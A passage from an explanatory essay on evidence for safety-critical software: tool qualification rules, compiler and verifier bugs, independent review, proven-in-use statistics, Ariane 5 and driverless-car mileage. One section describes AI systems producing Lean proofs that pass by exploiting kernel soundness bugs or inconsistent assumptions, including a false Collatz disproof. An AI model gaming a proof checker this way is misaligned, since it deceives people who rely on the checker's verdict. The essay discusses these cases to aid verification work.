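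The slides *5 Criteria for Credibility* are more dismissive of process arguments, describing them as arguments by "delegation" that have minimal credibility and are acceptable for consumers but not for producers. This is a fair objection to a producer who cites a standard instead of examining the product. However, the company that produces the shutdown software is also a consumer of compilers and analysers, and it can rarely examine how they work. It has to delegate some of its trust, and the standards have rules for how much.

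### Tools that insert errors and tools that miss them

A compiler, which translates a program into instructions for the processor, can insert a fault into a correct program, and so can a code generator. An analyser or a test tool does not change the program, so it does harm only if it misses a fault that is already there. Suppose that one module in 20 has a serious fault and an analyser misses one fault in 50. The analyser then lets through one faulty module in every 1,000 modules it checks. A code generator that inserted a serious fault into one module in 50 would produce 20 times as many faulty modules.

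*Enabling Cross-domain Reuse of Tool Qualification Certification Artefacts* (Gallina, Kashiyarandi and colleagues) describes a pattern common to the aviation, automotive and general industrial standards. Developers classify a tool by how much confidence they need in it. If its failure could be harmful, they qualify it by showing that they can rely on it for the intended use. They then use it within the limits set during qualification.

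Under DO-178C, a tool needs qualification only if it replaces or reduces a required activity and nobody verifies its output. A companion document, DO-330, defines five tool qualification levels (TQLs), of which TQL-1 is the most demanding. The TQL depends on how the tool is used and on the level of the software.

| Use of the tool | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its output becomes part of the software, so it could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
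| It could miss an error, and developers use its result to justify dropping other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| It could miss an error, and the other work continues | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

The middle row covers tools whose mistakes are more likely to go unnoticed. If developers skip some tests because the analyser found no errors, those tests can no longer catch what the analyser missed.

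The standard for road vehicles, ISO 26262, distinguishes less sharply between tools that can insert an error and tools that can miss one. Developers decide whether a malfunctioning tool could do either. If it could, they judge how likely they are to prevent or notice the malfunction. A high likelihood gives tool confidence level 1 (TCL1), which requires no qualification. A medium likelihood gives TCL2, and a low one gives TCL3. A car maker who compares the outputs of two code generators may therefore not need to qualify either. Qualification can rest on a record of past use, an assessment of how the toolmaker developed the tool, tests of the tool, or its development to a safety standard.

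Gallina and colleagues want toolmakers to reuse their qualification work across industries, and ISO 26262 makes this easier by accepting tools developed under DO-330 even for its most critical projects. They propose reusing the argument that, since the toolmaker carried out every required task, it followed the required process. This is the argument from compliance applied to the tool, and it has the same weakness, because a toolmaker can complete every task and still sell an analyser that misses overflows.

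Aircraft developers seldom qualify their compilers, because they test the compiled program and DO-178C accepts those tests as a check on the compiler's output. Relying on these tests is reasonable if compilers rarely introduce errors that the tests miss.

### Bugs in compilers

For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues spent three years looking for such mistakes. They wrote Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. The C standard leaves the meaning of many constructs open, so Csmith avoids or neutralises them so that each program has only one correct result. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the outputs. When one output differed from the rest, its compiler was probably at fault.

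The testing described in "Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" uncovered more than 325 previously unknown bugs, which were reported to 11 development teams. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others, and several were in routine use for safety-critical embedded systems. The version of the GCC compiler supplied with one release of Ubuntu Linux miscompiled even a simple comparison of two variables, so that 1 came out greater than 255. Twenty-three of the bugs appeared even when optimisation, the stage that rewrites code to run faster, was switched off, although engineers often assume that switching it off avoids compiler bugs.

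It is harder to say how often such bugs would affect real software. In the newest versions that Yang and colleagues tested, GCC miscompiled about 54 random programs in a million and another compiler, LLVM, about two. Developers had already fixed many of the bugs Csmith had found, which lowered the rate for this kind of program in particular. Shutdown software does not resemble a random program, so these rates do not transfer to it, just as a failure rate measured under the wrong operational profile would not.

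One of the 11 compilers was CompCert, which comes with a computer-checked mathematical proof. According to Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, the proof establishes that if CompCert succeeds in compiling a program, and the program runs without undefined behaviour, then the compiled code does what the source code specifies. In C, reading past the end of an array is undefined behaviour, so if the analyser gave a clean report but missed such an error, CompCert's proof would not cover the program.

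Yang and colleagues found six bugs in CompCert that silently produced wrong code, all in a part that its proof did not cover. Two other bugs came from the description of the target processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number in one instruction. The next tool in the chain rejected the bad instruction, so the faulty code would not have run. CompCert's developer extended the proof, partly in response to these reports. By early 2011, the development version was the only compiler tested in which Csmith had found no wrong-code bugs, after about six years of processor time. Csmith found bugs in the optimisation stages of all the other compilers but none in CompCert's.

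The Csmith tests of CompCert are some of the best evidence that proof improves software, because the researchers gave CompCert the same kind of test as its competitors and tried hard to break it. The tests covered only the features of C that Csmith could generate, which did not include floating-point numbers, strings or recursion.

Monniaux and Boulmé describe what CompCert's users must still trust. They must trust Coq, the proof assistant that checked the proof. People have found about one critical bug a year in Coq. Users must also trust Coq's translation of the verified code into the language OCaml, which produces the program that people run. CompCert may be the only major project that uses this translator, so few others would notice its faults. Links to unverified code are a further risk. In one example, a programmer declares in Coq that an outside function always returns at least 3,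 then connects a function that returns 0. Coq accepts a proof that a check succeeds, but the check fails when the program runs. CompCert's developers avoided making such assumptions about outside functions.

### Bugs in verified systems

Assumptions about unverified code caused bugs in three distributed systems examined in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017). In a distributed system, several computers cooperate over a network, for example by keeping copies of the same data. The rules that keep them in agreement, called protocols, are notoriously difficult to implement. The three systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, were research prototypes with machine-checked proofs of their protocol implementations. Over more than eight months, Fonseca and colleagues read the code, deliberately disrupted the network and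 storage, and found 16 bugs.

Eleven of the bugs were in or around the thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified part to the operating system. Verdi's programmers assumed that one read from a network connection would return a client's whole request, but sometimes it returned only part, and the server crashed. Chapar's programmers assumed that the network would never repeat a message, but the one they used can, so a repeated message could overwrite new data with old.

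Two bugs were in specifications, the statements of what the software should do. When Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet to disable its protection against repeated requests, the altered program still passed verification because the specification did not include that protection. IronFleet's developers disagreed that this was a bug, since they did not regard the protection as part of the property they had set out to prove.

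The other three bugs were in the verification tools, and two of them could produce a false report of success. When a user on Linux or macOS interrupted Dafny, the verifier used for IronFleet, it reported that it had verified the files and found no errors. The other false report came from IronFleet's build tool, which read the verifier's output to decide whether a program had passed. If the prover crashed, the output contained a line with an error count of zero, followed by a line about the crash. The build tool stopped reading after the first line and reported success, so a crash would have let any program pass, including one that asserted a falsehood. IronFleet's own distribution caused this crash because it contained a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, and the prover could not start.

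None of the 16 bugs was in a protocol. Fonseca and colleagues contrast this with four widely used unverified systems, where 12 of about 550 reported bugs were protocol bugs. At that rate, 16 randomly chosen bugs would contain no protocol bug about 70% of the time, so the contrast is weaker than it looks. But most of the 550 were in features that the prototypes lacked, such as management tools. Among bugs in protocols, communication, recovery and logging, about a fifth were in protocols, and at that rate it would be fairly unlikely for 11 bugs to include no protocol bug. The long, deliberate search for protocol bugs also makes the result more convincing.

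Jones (2017) raises another objection in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a post to the system safety mailing list. He says the verified systems should be compared with systems checked by other techniques, and that the useful question is which technique produces the most reliable software for the same resources. Fonseca and colleagues did not answer that question, but they showed where to look for bugs after a proof, because the faulty connecting code, specifications and scripts usually amounted to a few hundred lines. Their testing toolkit, which concentrates on these parts, detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

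### Proofs and code written by AI

Monniaux and Boulmé were not very worried about Coq's bugs. They assumed that nobody working on CompCert would exploit one deliberately, and thought it very unlikely that anyone would do so by accident without inspection or testing catching it. That reasoning is less reassuring when an AI system produces the proof by trying many approaches until the checker accepts one.

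AI systems now write programs and proofs in Lean, a programming language that is also a proof assistant. Slides from Lean (2026) report that a general-purpose AI converted the compression library zlib into Lean without human help, passed its test suite, and proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original data if the original is no larger than a stated limit. A program that left the data unchanged in both directions would satisfy the same theorem, so the tests are still needed to show that the Lean version compresses anything.

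kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break a Lean-verified version of zlib by running it on huge numbers of generated inputs. An extract in jmason.ie's post of the same title (2026) gives the result. In 105 million runs, the application code had no memory errors of the kinds that attackers usually exploit. The tests exposed two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered. One was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs. As with CompCert and the distributed systems, the proved part survived and the code next to it did not.

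Lean's checker also had bugs. Its core, the kernel, accepts or rejects every proof. The release notes for Lean (2026) describe one bug that Patrick Hulin found in July with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program could use it to make the kernel accept any theorem, true or false, but only if the program ran in the same process. The bug did not affect comparator, Lean's recommended tool for checking proofs from untrusted authors.

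A bug fixed six days later was more serious, because it could be exploited even with comparator. skybrian quotes the developers' account in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Ramana Kumar had used AI assistance to produce a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers, and had published it. The proof passed because it exploited a fault in the kernel. Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, and the developers released a fix within an hour of his report.

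In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described another way to prove a false theorem. Lean can evaluate a program with its ordinary evaluator or by compiling it first. For the same piece of text, one method gave an empty answer and the other did not, so Lean could prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so Lean could also prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

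People found these bugs by looking for them, so their discovery is weak evidence of how often an AI system would exploit one unprompted. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) said that AI proofs which exploit quirks of Lean had been rare so far but could become more common. Some of the tricks, such as placing inconsistent assumptions just before the theorem, need no bug in the kernel. He also warned that every axiom, a statement that a proof takes for granted, makes the proof twice as hard to trust. Anyone who relies on an AI's proof therefore has to read the theorem and its assumptions closely, even if they skip the steps.

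DO-330 and the current edition of IEC 61508 are older than AI coding assistants, but the aviation rule for tools can still be applied to them. An assistant needs no qualification if people review and test its code as they would a colleague's, because they are then verifying its output. If they stop checking because the assistant is usually right, it becomes a tool that could insert errors, and for level A software it must be qualified to TQL-1. To qualify it, they would have to specify what it must do and then verify that it does so. This is practical for a code generator that translates diagrams by fixed rules, but much harder for an assistant that accepts any request in English and may answer the same request differently each time.

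If the same assistant writes both the code and the tests, it may make the same error in both. For example, if it misreads "above 155 bar" as "165 bar" both times, the program will pass every test despite using the wrong limit.

### Whether the checker should be someone else

A programmer who tests her own code can repeat in the tests a mistake she made in the code. DO-178C therefore requires some checks to be independent, which for verification means that someone other than the author does the work, or a tool does the equivalent. It requires independence for 30 of the 71 objectives at level A, 18 at level B, 5 at level C and 2 at level D. Levels A and B have almost the same objectives, so a large part of the difference between them is who does the checking. If independence prevents many failures, level A software should fail less often than level B software, but the disputed C-130J figures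 cannot show whether it does.

IEC 61508 specifies how independent the people who assess a system's safety must be. An independent person is enough at SIL 1, but at SIL 4 the assessor must belong to an independent organisation. At the levels between, the choice depends on factors such as how complex or novel the design is.

Independent checking helps most when the author has made a mistake that someone else is unlikely to repeat. It helps less when the requirement is ambiguous, because a second reader may misunderstand it in the same way. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, 27 programs written by different people failed together more often than chance would predict. An outsider also knows less about the system and may miss a fault that one of its designers would spot.

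The FAA delegates checks to manufacturers' employees, accepting less independence in exchange for more knowledge and more reviewers. Rushby explains that these Designated Engineering Representatives take part throughout software development and hold structured reviews at set stages to check compliance with the guideline. He links the arrangement to money as well as expertise, since the European agencies charge applicants for their services and the FAA does not.

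The opposing case is that designees, as company employees, may give in to pressure from the company's schedule, as the congressional findings on the 737 MAX illustrate. Both sides can be right, because knowledge helps a reviewer find honest mistakes and independence helps her report mistakes the company would rather not hear about. A regulator could keep designees for detailed reviews and use its own staff for decisions where the company has the most at stake, such as how severe a failure would be. Rushby argues for using designees but gives no figures for how many faults they find or miss. Researchers could get such figures by planting faults in documents and having both employees and outsiders review them.

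### Who is competent to judge

An independent reviewer who does not understand static analysis adds little to the clean report. IEC 61508 requires organisations to ensure that people with safety responsibilities are competent for their particular duties, and to consider their training, technical knowledge, experience and qualifications. Nair and colleagues' taxonomy of evidence similarly defines staff competence as the skills or knowledge people need for their assigned activities. The documents it lists as evidence include qualifications, engineers' CVs, and information about tool training and reviewers' competence.

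These documents show what people have studied and where they have worked, but not how many real errors an engineer dismisses as false alarms, which the assessor of the clean report needs to know. A manager could find out by mixing warnings about known errors into those the engineer has to judge.

Competent assessors can reach very different conclusions from the same evidence, which is one reason to examine each conclusion. Graydon describes a study in which researchers asked 12 experts who had read the same material how likely it was that an example system's probability of failure fell into each of six bands. The experts then compared their reasoning and revised their estimates. Three still expressed their doubts by giving the system a very high failure rate. The average estimates of the other nine spanned two or three orders of magnitude. Each SIL covers one order of magnitude, so some of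 them would have placed the system two or three levels apart.

The researchers used one panel and one system to try out a way to model confidence, and they were not measuring how well assessors agree. The result is still consistent with the National Research Council's finding that evaluators disagreed about DO-178B until extra training brought them closer. But agreement doesn't show that evaluators are right, because those who learn the same interpretation will agree even if it is wrong, and nobody knew the true failure rate of the experts' example system.

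Attempts to replace this judgement with a procedure have made little progress. Weaver listed the competence of the people, the fitness of the tools and the known faults in the evidence as reasons to trust a result more or less, but left to future work the method for turning them into a level of confidence. Graydon found that later researchers had developed these ideas but had not produced a validated procedure that gives the same answer each time. Nair and colleagues mainly concluded from the 217 studies they reviewed that the field needs more empirical research with industry.

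### Who checks the checker

The evidence used to support a test result or proof needs support itself. A clean report from an analyser depends on the analyser, the analyser's qualification depends on tests, and those tests depend on a compiler and on the people who wrote down the expected results. For a bought product, the evidence may also include a certificate. *The role of certification in the safety demonstration of COTS EDDs*, on ready-made digital devices for nuclear plants, explains that assessors can judge a device's development directly from its records or indirectly from an existing certificate. An assessor who relies on the certificate also has to trust the certifier.

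Engineers can shorten this chain, though nobody can follow it to its end. Coq's users can build a proof with any method, including unreliable outside tools, because the kernel checks the finished proof. They need to trust the kernel but not the tools. CompCert uses a similar arrangement for some difficult tasks, such as deciding which values to keep in the processor's registers. Unverified code proposes an answer, and CompCert can check it before relying on it.

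Engineers can also test a checker by giving it something it should reject. Fonseca and colleagues deliberately made verification fail in several ways and checked whether the tools detected it. This exposed the build tool's false report of success. The engineer with the clean report could plant an overflow in the current version of the shutdown software and repeat the analysis. A second clean report would mean that something was wrong with the analyser, the settings or the folder.

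Graydon describes another approach, in which assessors list every reason they can think of to doubt a claim and count how many they have eliminated. A score of three out of four is easy to understand, but it is not a probability. If the list omits an important doubt, the score may be high even though the claim is probably false. To list every important doubt, IronFleet's developers would have had to consider that a build tool might stop reading too early.

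Diverse evidence can protect against doubts that nobody has listed. Yang and colleagues had no independent source of correct outputs for their random test programs, so they compared the outputs from several compilers and took the majority result as correct. They never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output, though the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment did. Their explanation is that most of the bugs were in stages that work on a compiler's internal representation of the program, which differs greatly between compilers.

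Lean's users can likewise check a proof with several kernels that different people wrote in different languages. Lean's release notes describe some kernel bugs that could affect even comparator unless users also ran an outside checker such as nanoda. Using several kernels protects better against accidents than against an adversary. Nanoda did not have the bug behind the false Collatz proof, but according to Lean (2026), it had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both.

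Shared inputs can also undo much of the benefit of a second analysis. In the calculation above, one analysis with a 10% chance of being invalid left a 4.1% chance of an error. A second analysis, equally reliable and fully independent, would reduce this to 0.4%. If half of each analysis's 10% came from a single shared cause, such as the wrong folder, two clean reports would instead leave a 2.2% chance of an error, and a third or fourth analyser reading from the same folder would hardly reduce it.

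Testing the installed program on the plant's own computer would help more. Such a test uses the real compiled code and the real integer size, and it does not depend on the folder, the analyser or the person who dismissed the warnings. Unlike a sound analysis, it cannot cover every input. But if the engineers have a separate source of expected results, a mistake that spoils the analysis is unlikely to spoil the test.

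## When does a record of trouble-free operation count as evidence?

An operating record has the same advantages as a test of the installed program on the plant's own computer, and customers supply the operating hours by using the product. A supplier may therefore make a proven-in-use claim, arguing that past operation justifies relying on a component in a new application. Tockey (2013), in *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, a message to the system safety mailing list, calls the term "hazardously misleading". He gives an example of half a page of code with so many possible inputs that a million tests a second since the Big Bang would have covered only a tiny fraction of them. An operating record can support a statistical claim at best, and only under strict conditions.

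### What has to be true of the record

A record of trouble-free operation counts as evidence under the same conditions as a statistical test. The software must be identical, the operational profile must be unchanged, and failures must be reliably detected. With an operating record, the supplier also depends on customers to report failures and has to know how long the software actually ran.

Suppose a furnace controller has run for 10 million hours with no reported failure. By the formula for failure-free running, the supplier can be 95% confident that its failure rate is at most 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Even if every failure is dangerous, this rate is well below the SIL 2 limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour. The table shows how flaws in the record affect this result.

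| Flaw in the record | Hours that still count | Upper limit per hour at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 million | 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| A tenth of failures go unreported, at random | 9 million | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Half the hours come from an older version | 5 million | 6.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Both | 4.5 million | 6.7 × 10⁻⁷ |

The SIL 2 claim holds despite both flaws, but only because the reports go missing at random. If operators always restart the controller after one kind of failure and never report it, the record puts no upper limit on how often that failure occurs. Nobody can count unreported failures directly, so the supplier would have to estimate their share, for example by comparing customers' reports with the controllers' internal logs.

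The hours can also mislead. A supplier who multiplies the number of units sold by the time since each sale will include units that sat in storerooms. For a shutdown function, the right measure is demands rather than hours. If the plant calls on the controller once every 50,000 hours, 10 million hours contain only 200 demands, which support a pfd of about 1.5 × 10⁻², in the SIL 1 band.

Most of these conditions concern the supplier's record-keeping, so the operating record needs process evidence to support it. Martyn Thomas, whose proposal Tockey quotes, wanted independent auditors to check every year how a company records failures and changes. The company would also have to report every failure, software change or unforeseen change in the operating environment to an independent assessor, who would decide whether the safety case was still valid. If the safety case was no longer valid, the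 owner would have to assure safety by other means or withdraw the system.

### What Annex D offers

Annex D of IEC 61508-7 gives guidance on evaluating existing software from its operating history. Its table lists the failure-free hours or demands needed for each safety integrity level (SIL), and Daniels and Tudor reproduce it in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. Ladkin and Littlewood calculate much smaller numbers for the same levels.

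| SIL | Hours for 95% confidence in Annex D | Hours for 95% confidence in Ladkin and Littlewood |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10⁶ | 3 × 10⁵ |
| 2 | 3 × 10⁷ | 3 × 10⁶ |
| 3 | 3 × 10⁸ | 3 × 10⁷ |
| 4 | 3 × 10⁹ | 3 × 10⁸ |

The annex requires enough hours to reach the lower edge of each band of failure rates, while Ladkin and Littlewood require only enough to get below the upper edge. The furnace controller's 10 million hours would therefore qualify it for SIL 1 under the annex and for SIL 2 under their table. (The reproduced annex also gives 4.6 × 10⁵ hours for 99% confidence at SIL 1. This must be a misprint, because greater confidence cannot take fewer hours.)

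Ladkin and Littlewood nevertheless call the annex "sparse and sometimes misleading". They object that it reserves its techniques for people competent in statistics, yet contains much less than a basic statistics course would teach, and that it does not clearly explain the conditions a developer must establish before using the formula. Assessors have told Ladkin that many developers just want to "put in the numbers" and read off a SIL.

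Ladkin (2015) notes in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* that the annex describes its approach as particularly appropriate for operating systems, which he thinks are among the hardest cases. An operating system retains information as it runs, so its behaviour may depend on everything it has received since it started. Ladkin therefore treats a whole run, from start-up to shut-down, as a single input. Hardly any such sequence occurs twice, and he argues that a new use would have to reproduce exactly the sequences in the record, which seems impossible to show.

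An operating record can be informative without containing every future input, as long as past and future inputs come from the same distribution, just as an opinion poll can be accurate without interviewing every voter. Ladkin's condition is stricter than the statistics require, but it reflects a real difficulty. When every sequence in a log occurs only once, an assessor has little basis for deciding whether the two distributions match.

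Ladkin (2013), in *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, reported that most people in the debate thought it implausible that companies would have good enough data even for SIL 2. In 2016 IEC published a separate specification for reusing existing software, which allows proven-in-use claims for functions at SIL 1 or SIL 2. Such specifications rank below full standards, and IEC publishes them when it cannot get enough support for a standard or when a subject is still developing.

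Strict statistical rules can also put a careful supplier at a disadvantage. *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"* (Ladkin, 2013) describes a fictitious company with half a million hours of trouble-free operation for a thoroughly analysed temperature sensor. This is enough for SIL 1 but not SIL 2, so the company tells a customer to come back in two or three years. The customer immediately buys from a competitor that has poorer records but follows the development measures for SIL 2, though the first company's sensor may well be safer. The standard allows this because it requires no statistical demonstration for software developed under its own measures.

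### Rules for aircraft and cars

The aviation guideline DO-178C allows some credit for product service history if the applicant can show that the history gives equivalent assurance, but it doesn't specify how many hours of operation are needed. The applicant has to address how well the supplier controlled versions and reported problems, how stable the software was, whether the old environment is relevant to the new one, what error rates occurred and how later modifications affect the case.

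DO-178C gives no guidance on models that predict reliability from development data, because those available "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". In *RE: Qualifying SW as "proven in use"* (2013), a contributor asked how this fits with accepting error rates observed in service. The two are compatible if the warning applies only to predictions from data such as code structure and defect detection, since a service history is a record of failures that happened. But someone still has to justify using that record to predict failures in a new aircraft. This may soon matter more, because Daniels and Tudor report that industry wants to use commercial and open-source software in aircraft based on its service history, and that a standards committee is working on guidance.

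ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, does specify how many hours of service are needed. It grades safety requirements by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the most demanding. At ASIL D, a component needs 1.2 × 10⁹ hours of service without an observable incident, meaning a reported failure that could have violated a safety goal. The figure is 1.2 × 10⁸ hours for ASIL B and C, and 1.2 × 10⁷ hours for ASIL A. The furnace controller's record would fall short even of the ASIL A figure.

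These hours correspond to a confidence level of only 70%. At 95%, the ASIL D record would support a rate of 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is above the target of 10⁻⁹. Car makers can collect such records, because a million cars that each run 400 hours a year accumulate 1.2 × 10⁹ hours in three years. But they can't easily ensure that drivers report every incident.

### When the use changes

Ladkin's fictitious sensor starts failing when its maker sells it for a harsher plant. The older plants normally ran at about 100°C. When the temperature occasionally spiked to 500°C, operators shut the plant down, and the sensor's software restarted with a clear memory. The new plant reaches such temperatures for a few hours every day, and new peripheral chips raise more error signals in the heat. The software has too little space to record several bursts of errors and stops working on the third. The sensor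 fails about once a fortnight, roughly 300 times the rate SIL 1 permits.

The sensor operated within its specification throughout, and IEC 61508 required only that the new use be "sufficiently similar" to the old. The textbook chapter *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains that similarity is not enough, because a slightly different profile can produce very different behaviour.

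The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket is the best-known real case. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), by an inquiry board chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions, traces the loss to software in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's position and motion. Engineers had reused the software from Ariane 4, where it had worked well. One part of it aligned the system before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds after liftoff, because on earlier rockets this had made it easier to restart a countdown that was stopped late. Ariane 5 did not need this part to run after liftoff.

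This part converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer. The engineers had protected four of seven such conversions against overflow. They left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that the values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was true of the velocity value on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed much faster. The number overflowed and the unit shut down. The backup unit had just failed the same way because it ran the same program. The main computer then treated diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket veered off course, began to break up and destroyed itself.

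The Ariane 4 record was genuine, but it was not evidence about speeds that Ariane 4 never reached. The board found that the specification for the reference system did not include Ariane 5's trajectory data, and that nobody had tested the unit with a simulation of that trajectory. Such a test would have been more useful than any number of further Ariane 4 flights.

Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, tried to calculate how much a change of use can matter. He divides a program into segments and counts how often each one runs. Write *L*(*j*) for the number of lines in segment *j*, *L* for the number in the whole program, *q*(*j*) for how often the segment ran per test and *q*′(*j*) for how often it runs in the new use. The upper limit on the failure rate is then multiplied by

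*S* = Σ (*L*(*j*) / *L*) × (*q*′(*j*) / *q*(*j*)).

In his example, a program runs a ten-line opening segment and then one of two ten-line branches. Under the old use, 99% of runs take the first branch and 1% take the second. The new use splits the runs equally, so the second branch runs 50 times as often, and the limit rises by a factor of 17. If the old split had been equal and the new one uneven, the limit would not have changed, because one branch would run more often and the other less, and the two effects would cancel out.

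Bishop concluded from this in the 2013 discussion that testers can make a program's failure rate much less sensitive to a change of use by deliberately exercising all parts of it fairly. Operators can't choose their inputs this way, but a record from several kinds of plant comes closer to fair coverage than a record from one kind.

Bishop's calculation assumes that a fault causes failures in proportion to how often its code segment runs. He admits that this assumption is open to challenge, and Ariane 5 shows why. The faulty conversion had also run during Ariane 4 flights, but on Ariane 5 it received a larger value. Counting how often it ran would therefore have given little warning.

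### Can deterministic software fail at random?

Some engineers reject the statistical method itself. In the 2013 discussion, Matthew Squair argued that neither a thousand nor a million hours of operation has any bearing on software safety, because software failures are systematic and not random. Ladkin replied that if the inputs arrive at random, the failures do too, which is the reasoning behind the pfd formula.

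Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology objected in *RE: Qualifying SW as "proven in use"* (2013) that any change in the software, the hardware, the controlled system or the environment invalidates all previous experience, unless someone can prove that the change will not lead to an accident. She also questioned whether inputs are random. NASA data from real aircraft showed errors occurring in bursts, apparently because the aircraft had flown near a boundary in the software and triggered many related faults together. In another study, a cluster of operating system errors came from hardware that was deteriorating before it failed.

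These cases undermine the simple formula, which assumes independence. A thousand hours of flying the same route in calm weather provide less evidence than a thousand hours sampled independently from all the conditions the aircraft will meet. The cases do not refute Ladkin's point that random inputs cause random failures, because a random process can still produce clusters.

Leveson cited Ariane 5 as disproof of the statistical argument. Ladkin answered that reusing the Ariane 4 software had broken one of the method's main conditions, because the inputs on the two rockets did not overlap. Leveson replied that the inputs differed at only one point in perhaps thousands. Both descriptions can be defended, depending on what counts as an input. No Ariane 5 flight resembles an Ariane 4 flight if an input is the whole sequence of readings during a flight, but almost everything matches if it is the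 range of each variable. An engineer who takes the second view could sincerely report that the conditions were met.

Leveson added that running a package millions of times does not mean running every statement that often, since some error-handling code may never run. She knew of no empirical evaluation of whether the method works in practice. Ladkin had mentioned the method's use on emergency systems in British nuclear plants, but she considered the absence of major accidents there only anecdotal evidence.

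Nine years later, in the journal of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional network, Daniels and Tudor supported their objection to the Bernoulli model with examples in which assuming a constant chance of success is unwarranted. One program adds one to a 16-bit counter each time it runs and fails when the counter returns to zero. It succeeds 65,535 times in a row, which by the usual formula gives 95% confidence in a probability of failure on demand below 5 × 10⁻⁵, but it fails on the next run. Another program mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it will run for 35,040 hours without trouble and fail on 29 February 2020.

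They also object to treating a million copies run for an hour each as equivalent to one copy run for a million hours, because one-hour runs cannot reveal a fault that takes two hours to develop.

Ladkin and Littlewood partly answer the problem of memory by pointing out that many protection systems return to a fixed starting state after each demand, so one demand cannot affect the next. The counter program would never fail if it restarted before each run. Other software must keep earlier inputs. For example, a function that detects a rapid rise in temperature stores a series of readings, but an assessor can treat the whole series as one input. Daniels and Tudor accept that the assumption may hold for a simple interlock with no memory.

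The leap-year program is a harder case. Its record breaks the conditions because the future contains a date that the past did not, but an assessor would have to know that the date mattered to the program. Comparing profiles protects only against differences that somebody thinks to compare. Bishop accepted that random inputs cause random failures but called a new environment "the big uncertainty", because it is difficult to show that two environments are the same.

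Daniels and Tudor say the method is flawed, and Ladkin says people misuse it, but both sides would reject most of the claims that suppliers want to make. Ladkin told Leveson that the method's assumptions mostly make it impractical for real software.

Daniels and Tudor also rely on an operating record, citing nearly 30 years of airline service as evidence that meeting the objectives of DO-178B and its successor has been sufficient. Their claim is about a standard rather than a failure rate, but it still depends on the assumption that future aircraft software will resemble past software closely enough for the record to apply.

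### Miles on the road

In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so matching that rate with 95% confidence would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are much more common, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars matched the human injury rate.

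Driverless fleets have since made part of this calculation practical. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers cars that Waymo operated without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. It compares their crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse. All three differences were statistically significant, though the last is based on very few crashes.

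A record of 56.7 million miles is too short to show that a fleet causes fewer deaths than human drivers. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human driving would lead to about 0.6 deaths over that distance, so even a record with no deaths would be unremarkable. A fleet could have far fewer injuries than human drivers and still have an unusual fault that rarely causes a crash but often kills when it does.

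The comparison also depends on the choice of human baseline. Police records miss many minor human crashes, while Waymo has to report nearly all of its own, so researchers have to adjust the human figures. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars, so sober drivers in new cars would be a more demanding baseline. The researchers worked for Waymo. Peer-reviewed publication and public crash reports make their results easier to check, but aren't a substitute for an independent analysis.

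Software updates create a further difficulty, because the 56.7 million miles were driven by more than one version of the software. In May 2025 Waymo recalled about 1,200 cars because older versions could drive into gates, chains and similar barriers, although it had already installed a correction. The corrected software was better at avoiding these barriers, but the earlier miles were driven by a different program.

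If assessors applied the proven-in-use conditions strictly, they would restart the mileage count after each update. A large fleet might still cover Kalra and Paddock's 3.9 million miles for injuries within weeks, but it could not cover the 275 million miles for deaths between updates, so a strict count would never support a conclusion about deaths. Combining the miles from all versions gives a larger total, but it mainly describes how safe the company's releases have been so far. To apply that record to the newest release, assessors need evidence that the update did not make the software worse, and much of that evidence has to come from how the company develops and tests its updates.

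## How can both kinds of evidence enter one calculation?

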